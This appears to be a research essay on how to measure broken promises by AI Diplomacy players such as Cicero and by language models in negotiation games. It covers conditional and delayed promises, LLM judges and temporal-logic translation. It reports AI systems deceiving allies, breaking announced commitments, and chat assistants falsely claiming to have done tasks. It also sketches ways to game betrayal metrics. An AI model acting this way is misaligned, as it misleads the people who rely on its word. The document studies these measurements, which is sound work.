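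Whether Cicero was sincere and whether it had an excuse are separate questions. Even if every message matched its plans when sent, it still broke its promise to England if it then helped Germany attack. No units move during the talks, so nothing changed between the promise and the deadline except what the players had said to one another. Cicero had already helped to plan the attack on the North Sea when it promised to protect England, and it could easily have told England that it was withdrawing the offer. The excuse therefore fails on foreseeability, cause and notice.

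Cicero's failure to tell players when its plans changed was a general problem. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* points out that Cicero could state a plan, change it seconds later, and continue the conversation without mentioning the change. This affected the other player much as a lie would have.

In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite an agreement not to. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. As in the exchange between England and Germany, fear alone doesn't release Austria from the agreement. A judge should also be careful with reasons that players give only after a breach. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* gives the example of a player who claims to have mistyped an order, which may be a lie to hide a broken commitment.

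Cicero is not unusually dishonest for a Diplomacy player. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) reports that the same study found humans deceived more. But a promisor that can change its plan after every message needs to tell its allies when the plan changes.

### What players expect from an ally

Experienced players differ over how often betrayal is worthwhile. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Goff, who has won three world championships, as saying that backstabbing is a poor option and that he feels he has failed when he has to do it, but says he is probably unusually cooperative. MetaAI_Official also says that the best players lie very rarely, because lies destroy the trust they have built. *We need to talk about Cicero*, however, quotes Siobhan Nolen, president of the North American Diplomacy Federation, as saying that "top level players pick their moments to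 be ruthless".

The scoring system affects when players choose to backstab. In *On the Diplomacy AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who has played Diplomacy, discusses one of Cicero's games, which ended after 1908 and ranked players by their results. He thinks this made it right to backstab the leaders. The scoring also rewarded players for partly cooperating with the powers they were fighting, though he finds that people often get angry at anyone who tries this.

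These are mostly views about what wins games, and a winning move can still break a promise. If everyone knew the game would end after fall 1908, reaching that turn isn't a change of circumstances, so a player who promised peace to the end and then attacks on that turn has no excuse. A player who wants to be free to attack in the last year can promise peace only through 1907.

Players can also agree on what Italy promised but disagree about whether it should take Vienna. Someone who plays like Goff might leave the city alone, while a more ruthless player might take it and accept losing Austria's trust. Italy would still have broken its word by staying in Tyrolia to prepare the attack.

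## How are conditions and dates recovered from free-text messages?

Real players rarely write promises as clear as Italy's offer over Munich. They spread a promise over several messages, leave out the unit or the season, and use "if" to be polite rather than to set a condition. Before anyone can test a condition or a due date, they have to work out who promised to do what, when and on what condition, and whether the other side accepted.

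### Promises in real messages

Peskov, Cheng and colleagues published 17,289 private messages from 12 online games with *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020). A program forwarded each message only after the sender had marked it as true or a lie, and the recipient then marked whether they believed it. The sender's mark shows what they intended at the time, so they may still have broken a promise they marked as true.

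The dataset's web page, *Diplomacy*, reproduces a whole conversation between Russia and Turkey. Before F1902M, Turkey asked Russia to withdraw its fleet from the Black Sea. Russia answered only the next spring, when it apologised for missing the message and wrote, "ill do that this turn". Those five words don't contain the whole promise:

| What to recover | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
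| Promisor and promisee | Russia and Turkey | The sender and recipient fields |
| Antecedent | None | Neither message sets a condition |
| Consequent | Russia orders its fleet out of the Black Sea | "That" refers to Turkey's request |
| Due date | S1903M | "This turn" and the date of the message |
| Acceptance | Not needed | Turkey had asked for the move |

Earlier in the same conversation, in spring 1901, Turkey suggested a demilitarised zone in the Black Sea and Russia agreed, but neither gave an end date. If such a zone lasts until someone ends it, Russia was already in breach when Turkey asked it to withdraw. But Turkey asked as if for a favour and didn't mention the zone, so perhaps both had abandoned it. Russia had marked its acceptance as a lie, but that doesn't show how long the zone was supposed to last.

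A search for words like "if" and "unless" turns up many messages without a conditional promise. These are all from the same collection:

| Words | What they do | Promise? |
|---|---|---|
| "If it's not too much too ask" | Soften Turkey's request about the fleet | No |
| "Italy's landing a army in Syr this fall unless you can stop it" | Predict an Italian move | No |
| "Just as long as it suits you" | Accuse Italy of being loyal only when convenient | No |
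| "I literally will not message anyone else until you and I have a plan" | Promise silence until an event | Yes, but only the messages can show whether the sender kept it |

Other collections have clearer examples. In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Germany suggests that Austria "move your armies east and then I will support you", and adds a plan for "next year". Austria says it sounds perfect. "Then" may make the support conditional on Austria's move or only put the two in order, and "next year" covers two movement phases. In a game from *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Italy is open to working with Turkey against Austria "As long as you don't build too many fleets". This is clearly a condition, but testing it requires deciding how many fleets are too many.

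### Messages as graphs

One way to recover these parts is to have software parse the messages. (Duffy and colleagues skip this step and ask a language model to judge the promises directly.) *More Victories, Less Cooperation* uses Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom. In one exchange, Turkey says it is in if Italy retreats from Serbia into Budapest. Italy answers, "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged". A correct graph of Italy's answer would look roughly like this:

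```
retreat
  who:        Italy
  from:       Serbia
  to:         Budapest
  condition:  dislodge
                what:  the Italian unit in Serbia
```

The parser produced "I will move to Serbia" instead. Italy gave no such order, so the researchers' detector reported a broken commitment. The parser had lost both the condition and the meaning of "that". It had also lost the date, since a retreat belongs to the phase after the movement orders. (The paper describes the unit in Serbia as Turkish, but Turkey's "you" suggests that it was Italian. A look at the board would settle this.)

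To train the parser, annotators labelled 8,878 utterances from Peskov and colleagues' dataset of games. They could see the sender, the recipient, the season and, where available, the map. About half (4,412) described no action in the game. Of the other 4,466, only 598 (13 per cent) contained all the necessary information. The rest omitted details such as a unit's type, place or nationality, or what the speaker was agreeing to.

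The researchers measured the parser with SMATCH, which scores how well two graphs overlap from 0 to 100. A general parser scored 22.8. Training on Diplomacy messages raised the score to 61.9, and adding information such as who was speaking to whom raised it to 66.6. The best version still made many errors, and an error in one part of the graph can change the meaning of the promise.

The detector then compares each action that a player has agreed to with that player's final orders for the turn. If the action isn't among them, the commitment counts as broken. The test doesn't use the annotators' label for conditions, and it has no way to represent a later date. Even with a perfect graph of Italy's offer over Munich, the detector would therefore check for the departure in F1902M.

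In a test on 4,792 messages, experts found 28 deceptive ones. The detector flagged 39 messages and was right about 20 of them, which gives a precision of 51 per cent and a recall of 71 per cent. The 19 false alarms are 0.4 per cent of the honest messages, but they nearly equal the correct flags in number because deception is rare. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) likewise finds that deceptive moves make up fewer than 1.7 per cent of the messages in the Peskov games.

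The detector also looks back only one message. In one long conversation, France and Germany agreed to demilitarise their border, and the detector missed the breach when Germany moved into the Ruhr. When a message is a short answer such as "Sure", the parser sometimes outputs a move that the speaker never mentioned.

Across 24 games between humans and Cicero, the detector reported broken commitments in 1.2 per cent of humans' messages to Cicero, 1.5 per cent of their messages to each other, and 0.76 per cent of Cicero's messages to humans. Humans nevertheless suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. About half of the detector's reports were wrong in the test, so the difference between humans and Cicero is uncertain, especially if one of them makes more promises with conditions or later dates.

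### Cicero's intents

Cicero's developers linked messages to orders without parsing the sentences. They attached an "intent" to each message, a list of orders that the sender and recipient would probably give if they said nothing more. An intent runs from the current turn through the next movement turn, according to the supplement to the paper by Bakhtin and colleagues.

An intent for a message sent before F1902M therefore includes S1903M, the phase in which Italy promised to leave Tyrolia. If Italy had made the same promise before S1902M, the intent would have stopped at F1902M and not covered the withdrawal. The longer deal over Munich is also not fully covered, because its last step is in F1903M.

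The developers labeled old messages with intents by using a model to predict both players' orders from the conversation up to each message. Before each prediction, they added two invented messages in which each player told the other, "I've entered those orders." The labels are therefore the orders predicted as if the players had agreed, even if the recipient went on to refuse.

The developers checked this method on 194 messages they had labelled by hand. The basic model's predictions contained the right orders 77 per cent of the time. This rose to 87 per cent when they started from a model trained on Diplomacy dialogue, to 93 per cent when they added the invented messages, and to 97 per cent when they left out the 5 per cent of turns that looked most like lies. These figures don't show how well intents capture conditions or dates. One of the test messages was a request for a single order,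 a move from Munich to Burgundy, and not a promise by the sender.

An intent also can't express a condition. For the bargain over Munich, it could list Austria's support in F1902M and Italy's departure in S1903M, but it couldn't show that the second depends on the first. Dates can be unclear too. In a sample message written by a model, Turkey asks Austria for support into the Ionian Sea. The attached intent lists that support in both F1902M and S1903M, so it doesn't show whether Turkey was asking for one support or two.

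Cicero chose its orders for the current turn by strategic planning. For later turns, it took the most likely orders from a model that imitates human players, both to save time and because so much could change before then. Cicero also had a filter to block messages that contradicted its intent, but the filter checked only the sender's orders for the current turn. A promise about next spring therefore had less planning behind it than one about this fall, and this filter wouldn't have blocked it for contradicting the orders Cicero had listed for itself for the spring.

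### Checking formal strings

A person or program can also translate messages into DAIDE tokens. SHADE-AI's package DAIDE++ checks that the tokens are well formed and converts them into an object whose parts a program can look up, such as the members of an alliance. Users can also restrict which tokens are allowed. For example, a grammar limited to proposals, orders and alliances rejects an offer of peace.

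This catches malformed strings, but not well-formed ones that mistranslate the message. If a translator turns "next spring" into FOR (FAL 1903), the package will accept it. A program can catch some of these errors by comparing the string with the game to check whether Italy has an army in Tyrolia, whether that army can reach Venice and whether the due date comes after the message. But the wrong date, F1903M, would pass all three checks, so someone still has to compare the date with the English message.

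### From English to temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about a sequence of events. Besides "and", "or" and "if", it has operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Engineers use it to state what a system must do, so most studies of translating natural language into LTL use technical requirements or instructions rather than promises. According to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), language models are now the most common translators and do better than earlier neural ones on shared tests.

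Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six language models 15 requirements taken from real software documents. Each model translated every requirement five times, producing 450 formulas, and the researchers checked them by hand. On average, GPT 5.2 was right on the first attempt 83 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 75 per cent and GPT 5-mini 63 per cent. The type of requirement mattered more than the model:

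| Type of requirement | Similar promise in Diplomacy | Right on first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Simple "until" | "I'll stay out of Tyrolia until 1904" | 97% |
| "Until" with several stopping conditions | "I'll keep attacking until Munich falls or you make peace" | 100% |
| "If", with "next" or "eventually" | "If you support me now, I'll leave next turn" | 63% |
| Different rules for different people | "You can use the Black Sea, but I'll stay out" | 27% |
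| Permission with an exception | "You can enter Tyrolia except in the fall" | 17% |

Each row reports 30 attempts at a single requirement, so the percentages are rough. Still, the bargain over Munich is most like the requirement in the third row, which the models got wrong in more than a third of attempts.

The models often made the same mistake in the last row. In the Tyrolia example, this would mean writing "if it isn't fall, you can enter". That doesn't forbid entry in the fall, so a player who entered then would break no rule. The correct formula must also prohibit entry in the fall. Italy's promise to leave if Austria helps needs no such addition, because its "if" doesn't mean "only if". A translator therefore has to distinguish permissions from promises.

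In the fourth row, the models tended to leave out one side of the rule. Omissions were also the most common error overall, with 32 formulas leaving out part of the requirement. There were 23 formulas that could be true even when someone had violated the requirement, and 18 that lacked a necessary time operator. Newcomb and Ochoa advise developers to check every formula with an "if" by hand.

Translating the same text repeatedly and checking whether the formulas match is not a reliable way to find errors, because a model that makes the same mistake every time would pass. GPT 5.2 had the best success rate but was the least likely to write the same formula twice, partly because it expressed the same meaning in different ways.

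*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) reports that translation succeeds less often as the English gets longer and as the formula contains more nested time operators. Badly worded test sentences can also cause failures. When people checked the test sentences, they rewrote 29.3 per cent of them, and the models' success rate rose by about 10 percentage points.

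A translator can also get the logic of a message right but connect it to the wrong units or provinces. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) notes that earlier tests with near-perfect scores ignored this step, called grounding. In Diplomacy, grounding means working out that "support me there" refers to the order A SIL S A BOH - MUN. This may be harder than getting the logic right, because few messages name every unit and province.

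Some translators choose a pattern from a list and fill in the blanks instead of writing a formula from scratch. This would suit promises, because there are only a few main time patterns: in a given phase, by a given phase, or from one phase until another. An annotator could check each choice without knowing formal logic.

### One message, two records

Some messages are ambiguous even to a careful reader. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* gives a real example in which England tells Germany that it "can steal STP from Russia if you're in SWE next turn", and adds, "I will support you there." STP is St Petersburg and SWE is Sweden. England has a fleet in Norway, which borders both, and Germany has a fleet in the Skagerrak, next to Sweden. Suppose England writes this before S1902M.

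The annotators took "there" to mean Sweden. To be in Sweden next turn, Germany has to order the move this turn, so England's support is due at once. But "there" could also mean St Petersburg, the centre that Germany is supposed to steal:

```
RECORD A: "there" is Sweden
C(England, Germany, 1,
  England orders F NWY S F SKA - SWE in S1902M)

RECORD B: "there" is St Petersburg
C(England, Germany,
  the German fleet is in Sweden at the start of F1902M,
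  England supports its first move into St Petersburg)
```

In record A the promise is unconditional, and the "if" belongs to advice about St Petersburg. In record B the "if" introduces the promise's antecedent. Sweden doesn't border St Petersburg, so the German fleet must first pass through Finland or the Gulf of Bothnia, and the support is due in S1903M at the earliest.

| What happens | Record A | Record B |
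|---|---|---|
| England supports Germany into Sweden but not into St Petersburg | Kept | Broken |
| Germany enters Sweden alone, and England later supports it into St Petersburg | Broken | Kept |
| England supports the move to Sweden, but it bounces and Germany never gets in | Kept | Lapsed |
| England gives both supports | Kept | Kept |

An annotator should first try to rule out one of the records. If England's fleet were in the Barents Sea, it could reach St Petersburg but not Sweden, and record A would be very unlikely. The conversation may help too. The reply "Great, I'm moving to Sweden" fits both records, but "Thanks, I couldn't get into Sweden alone" points to record A.

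If both records are still plausible, and Germany could reasonably have relied on either, the annotator should keep both. As with other tests, the annotator must decide this before looking at the orders. The ambiguity matters only if the two records lead to different verdicts, in which case the annotator should count the promise separately. Suppose that, of 40 promises in force, 26 are kept and 8 broken on any reading, and the other 6 are kept on one reading and broken on another. The share kept is then between 65 and 80 per cent.

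Some unclear wording needs only one record. Italy's "too many fleets" has one meaning with an uncertain limit, so one record is enough, with a note that the message doesn't give a number.

Software can help find the ambiguous cases. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes a translator that keeps a set of possible translations and asks the user for help when it can't narrow them down. With accuracy targets of 95, 97 and 99 per cent, it was right 94.4, 96.8 and 99.2 per cent of the time, and it asked for help in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. The test instructions were similar to those used to calibrate it. Diplomacy messages vary more, so it would probably have to ask more often.

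Two candidate translations may differ in form but mean the same thing, so a program should test them on a few short invented game records, like the rows of the table about Sweden, rather than ask for help whenever the formulas differ. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* supplies sample sequences of events for this kind of test. If both translations give the same verdict on every sample, the annotator can probably keep either one. Where the verdicts differ, the annotator can see which events matter and search the messages for evidence about them.

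## What do measured betrayal rates mean when conditions and later turns are left out?

Researchers often judge each promise separately, then calculate a betrayal rate, the share of promises a player broke. That rate depends heavily on how they treat promises that lapsed or weren't yet due.

Duffy and colleagues measured betrayal rates for four language models: Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi-K2 and Mistral Small. They first released the study in 2025, and it appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in March 2026. Each model played eight games as France, mostly against small models. Games ran no later than the game year 1925, and players had three rounds of negotiation before each set of movement orders.

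Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, acted as judges. One copy, the finder, marked which of France's messages contained a promise and gave each promise a type and a confidence score. If it found several candidates, the researchers kept only the one with the highest confidence. The other copy, the verdict judge, compared that promise with the next set of orders and answered true if France had kept it or false if it had not.

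The table gives each type's share of a model's promises, with the share of that type that the model broke in brackets:

| Type of promise | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence, such as a non-aggression pact | 8% (34%) | 15% (19%) | 13% (49%) | 28% (29%) |
| Neutrality, or staying out of a conflict | 49% (25%) | 42% (10%) | 30% (30%) | 32% (23%) |
| Offence, such as a joint attack | 26% (62%) | 25% (60%) | 48% (62%) | 5% (78%) |
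| Support for another power's units or position | 18% (74%) | 18% (66%) | 8% (72%) | 35% (76%) |

The mean betrayal rate ranged from 35.2 per cent for Gemini to 51.2 per cent for Kimi-K2. Part of that gap comes from the kinds of promises each model made. If Gemini had made the same mix of promises as Kimi-K2, nearly half of which were about joint attacks, but kept its own betrayal rate for each type, its overall rate would have been about 40 per cent.

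All four models broke between 66 and 76 per cent of their support promises. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models promise neutrality because it is easy to keep, and break the promises that would limit their freedom most. A simpler possible explanation is that a power can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while a support requires one exact order. The software also lists possible orders for each model but leaves out supports for other powers' units, so the model has to work out those orders itself. Some of the broken support promises may be failed attempts to keep them.

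To test the judging, the researchers ran GPT-4o on 50 messages at three temperatures (a setting that controls how much its answers vary). The copies gave the same answer 84 per cent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With these figures, chance agreement must be 68 per cent, since (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Chance agreement can be that high when one answer is much more common than the other. Duffy and colleagues call 0.5 moderate agreement. The agreement is between copies of the same model, so it can't reveal a mistake they all make, such as ignoring an "if".

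### What the next set of orders can get wrong

The finder's instructions mention promises of the form "If you..., then I..." and allow it to label them "conditional". The verdict judge's instructions don't tell it to test the condition. They ask for a verdict based on the sender's actions, and the only possible answers are true and false, so the judge can't answer that a promise lapsed or isn't due yet. This permits several errors:

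| Promise | What happens | Possible verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If you support me, I'll support you" | Neither gives support | Broken | Lapsed |
| "I'll leave Tyrolia next spring" | The army stays in the fall and leaves in the spring | Broken | Kept |
| "I'll stay out of Tyrolia until 1904" | The army stays out for one phase, then enters | Kept | Broken |
| "Let's attack Munich together" | The other power refuses, so nobody attacks | Broken | No agreement |

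The last error can occur because the finder is instructed to count "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements, even if no one accepts. This may matter most for promises of joint attacks. The "conditional" label is also too narrow because it covers only promises that depend on the recipient's action. A promise to another power that depends on what Russia does may be labeled unconditional.

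The error about staying out of Tyrolia makes the promisor look more faithful, which may be another reason the models seem to keep their neutrality promises so well.

GPT-4o may have noticed some of the conditions and dates without being told to look for them. The published betrayal rates don't separate conditional promises from the rest, so the size of these errors is unknown, and so is their direction. Suppose that a certain share of a model's promises had lapsed or weren't yet due when the judge saw them. The rate among the remaining promises depends on how the judge treated that share:

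| Share lapsed or not yet due | Kimi-K2, if the judge called them all broken | Gemini, if the judge called them all broken | Kimi-K2, if the judge called them all kept | Gemini, if the judge called them all kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51% | 35% | 51% | 35% |
| 10% | 46% | 28% | 57% | 39% |
| 20% | 39% | 19% | 64% | 44% |

Even the ranking of the models may be wrong, because one model may make more conditional offers than another. If the judge had wrongly called 35 per cent of Kimi-K2's promises broken in this way, and 10 per cent of Gemini's, the corrected rates would be 25 per cent for Kimi-K2 and 28 per cent for Gemini.

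A promise can fall due after the phase in which it is made, as happened in one game that Duffy and colleagues describe in detail. In F1906M Kimi-K2, playing France, told Italy to withdraw its armies from Tyrolia and Venice and wrote, "If you comply, I will redirect A PIE to TUS". France also offered peace if Italy complied and threatened war if it didn't. Italy complied, and France invaded in S1908M. France couldn't see whether Italy had complied until the F1906M orders were out, so checking France's promises against those orders would have been too early. That check would also have missed the invasion three movement phases later, though a check of some later French promise might have caught it.

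### A hundred promises, counted twice

An invented set of 100 promises shows how much the two ways of counting can differ. Fifty are plain promises about the next orders, 30 are conditional promises about the next orders, and 20 are unconditional promises to do something on a later turn. A naive checker looks only for the promised act in the next set of orders.

| Kind of promise | What happens | Breaches according to the naive checker | Breaches of promises in force and due |
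|---|---|---|---|
| 50 plain | 20 are broken | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| 30 conditional | 12 come into force, and 6 of those are broken; 18 lapse, and 15 of those are not performed | 21 of 30 | 6 of 12 |
| 20 for a later turn | None is performed at once; 12 are kept when due | 20 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| All 100 | | 61 of 100, or 61% | 34 of 82, or 41% |

The naive checker reports 27 breaches that never happened. Of these promises, 15 had lapsed and the promisors kept the other 12 on time. The other 34 breaches it reports are real, though it reports 8 of them before the promisor has done anything wrong. Fixing only one of the two problems isn't enough. Leaving out the lapsed promises but still checking every date too early gives 46 breaches in 82 promises, or 56 per cent. Waiting for the due dates but ignoring conditions gives 49 breaches in 100 promises.

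The naive rate isn't always too high. Suppose the 20 later promises are to stay out of a province for a year, and 8 promisors enter it after a season or two. The naive checker finds no violation in the next orders, so it counts all 20 as kept. It reports 20 + 21 + 0 = 41 breaches out of 100, while the correct figure is still 34 of 82. Both round to 41 per cent, even though the checker has reported 15 breaches that never happened and missed 8 that did, so a plausible rate doesn't prove that the method is sound.

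### Ways to report the difficult cases

Researchers have at least three ways to treat the 18 lapsed promises, and a player who knows the rule can exploit any of them:

| Treatment of lapsed promises | Share broken | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 34 of 82, or 41% | Attach conditions that will fail to promises you expect to break |
| Count them as kept | 34 of 100, or 34% | Make many extra promises with impossible conditions |
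| Count them as broken unless performed | 49 of 100, or 49% | Make no conditional offers |

Counting unperformed lapsed promises as broken also lets a rival damage Italy's record by asking for a conditional promise and then not meeting the condition. Counting them as kept, as the material conditional does, rewards empty promises. If Italy made 100 more promises that depended on Turkey taking London by next spring, its betrayal rate would halve to 17 per cent.

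Leaving lapsed promises out is the best of the three, but a player can still use it to hide breaches. Suppose one player made all 100 promises and had added the condition about London to 14 of the plain ones it later broke. Those 14 would lapse, and its rate would fall from 34 of 82 to 20 of 68, or 29 per cent, although its orders would be the same.

Researchers can make this trick visible by publishing how many conditions came true. The share was 12 of 30 (40 per cent) in the original record, and falls to 12 of 44 (27 per cent) after the player adds the 14 empty conditions. A low share doesn't prove bad faith, since other players may have refused fair offers. An annotator should also record, before looking at later orders, whether the condition had a realistic chance of being met when the promisor set it. For example, a condition that Turkey take London within a season has no realistic chance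 if Turkey has no fleet outside the Mediterranean.

Duffy and colleagues' software gives each model the game's final year, so a model could make generous promises that never come due, such as promises for 1926 in a game that stops after 1925. Besides listing pending promises separately, a study should flag any dated after a known last turn.

Excuses should be recorded in a separate column, because a justified breach is still a breach. If 4 of the 34 breaches were justified, the rate should remain 34 of 82, with a note about the 4. Removing them from both counts would give 30 of 78, or 38 per cent.

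Duffy and colleagues don't make clear in their instructions to the verdict judge whether pressure excuses a broken promise. They tell the judge that "Context matters", ask whether the promisor was under severe pressure, and provide a label for promises broken under pressure. One judge could call a promise kept because France had to defend Paris, while another could call it broken and add the label. The instructions should require the judge to decide whether France did what it promised before considering why.

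A short account of the 100 promises then looks like this:

```
Promises found                  100
  Lapsed                         18    (3 performed anyway)
  Pending when the games ended    0
  In force and due               82
    Kept                         48
    Broken                       34    (4 with an accepted excuse)

Conditions met                   12 of 30
Broken, plain promises           20 of 50    40%
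Broken, conditional promises      6 of 12    50%
Broken, later promises            8 of 20    40%
```

Readers who prefer another rule can work out their own rate from these counts.

### Announced actions in simpler games

Two studies from 2026 avoid most of these difficulties by using games in which players announce one action for the current round, without conditions or delays.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six single-round games. In one, diners who will split the bill equally each choose a cheap or an expensive dish. The researchers told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked for its actual choice. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

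The models hadn't chosen these announcements and were instructed to maximise their own outcome. Before acting, they also learned what the others had announced. In the El Farol Bar game, going to the bar is worthwhile only if fewer than half of the players go. If all five announce that they're going, a player does better to stay at home. Someone who says "I'm going" may well mean "unless it's packed", but the study counts staying at home after saying this as a lie. The 56.6 per cent may therefore include some choices that people would excuse because of an unstated condition.

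Shi and colleagues usefully calculate the rate of each kind of lie from only the scenarios in which a player could tell one. Models told lies that benefited them without harming the group in 72.9 per cent of the scenarios that allowed it, and lies that benefited them at the group's expense in 38.4 per cent of those that allowed that. A Diplomacy study could similarly report a separate rate for promises that the promisor had something to gain by breaking. If Italy never had a fleet near Norway, forty kept promises to leave Norway alone are weak evidence that it keeps its word. This rate would be harder to calculate in Diplomacy because someone has to estimate what a breach would have been worth, whereas the study's small games have fixed payoffs.

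In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models write their own announcements in ten-round versions of the same six games. Each of five players wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. When all the players were the same model, the share of broken announcements ranged from 0 to 98.6 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game where the reward depends on the player who makes the least effort, but broke 61.9 per cent in a game where somebody has to volunteer to bear a cost.

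A high betrayal rate didn't always mean that anyone suffered. In the shared-bill game, groups of Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4 per cent of their announcements, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and averaged 2.99 points per player per round. Groups of GPT-5.2 broke a similar share, 96.7 per cent, but ordered the expensive dish every time and averaged only 2.00 points.

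The models' plans in this study may have had conditions that the coding leaves out. In the private planning step, each model has to say how it will react to what the others announce, but the study records only one intended action and one announced action. A model might plan to order the cheap dish unless most of the others announce the expensive one. If it announces "cheap" and then switches after hearing the others, the study classes the switch as impulsive, although the model had planned for it. In the volunteering game, 27.9 per cent of GPT-5.2's choices were classed as impulsive, and some of them could have been planned in this way.

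### Promises that were empty from the start

In *Empty Commitments*, Tang and colleagues include both a condition and a time window in their definition of a commitment. They study chat assistants rather than Diplomacy players, and ask whether an assistant was able to keep its promise when it made it. An assistant without a scheduler makes an empty commitment when it says "I'll remind you tomorrow", because it won't run again until the user writes.

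Four small open-weight models received 293 requests, such as reminders and callbacks. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9 per cent of their responses failed. In 37.2 per cent the model made an empty commitment, and in 8.7 per cent it claimed to have done something that it hadn't. The larger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 per cent, though it also judged its own replies.

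| Study | What the models promise | Conditions | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy and colleagues | Anything they write in Diplomacy messages | Labelled but not tested | Not tested |
| Shi and colleagues, one round | One action, which the researchers assign | None | None |
| Shi and colleagues, ten rounds | One action per round, which the models choose | None recorded | None |
| Tang and colleagues | Acts after the conversation turn ends | In the definition; promises that wait for the user's next message have a separate count | In the definition, but the study follows no promise to its due date |

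Tang and colleagues also show how much a missed condition can matter. When the models had a scheduler, 16.4 per cent of the promises that needed it came without a call to it. But more than half of these promises were in replies such as "What time tomorrow would you like me to remind you?", where the promise was in effect conditional on the user's answer. Without those replies, the rate was 7.6 per cent. Reading conditional promises as plain ones had therefore more than doubled the measured failure rate, though these figures come from office-style requests and can't be carried over to Diplomacy.

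They compared their automatic judge's labels with 400 human labels and found that the judge tended to report too many failures. If every such disagreement counts as a false alarm, the rate falls from 45.9 per cent to a lower limit of 31.5 per cent, and they publish both figures. Duffy and colleagues' method could produce a similar lower limit for Diplomacy if people rechecked a sample of the promises that GPT-4o labelled broken against their conditions and due dates.

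Tang and colleagues calculate their margins of error by resampling whole requests rather than single responses, because responses to the same request aren't independent. Promises within one Diplomacy game aren't independent either. A single war can make France break several promises at once, so the promises from eight games per model provide less evidence than the same number of independent promises would. A researcher should therefore resample whole games rather than single promises.

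Some Diplomacy promises are also impossible to keep when a player makes them. If Austria promises before F1902M that its army in Vienna will support Italy into Munich that fall, it can't do so, because Vienna doesn't border Munich. A checker will correctly report a breach, but Austria could not have kept its word. It may have been bluffing or misread the map, as language models often do. A separate label for such promises would keep mistakes about geography out of a measure of betrayal. For a promise about a later turn, the checker has to test whether the unit could get into position in time. The army in Vienna could move to Bohemia in S1903M, if Italy has left that province empty, and support an attack on Munich in F1903M.
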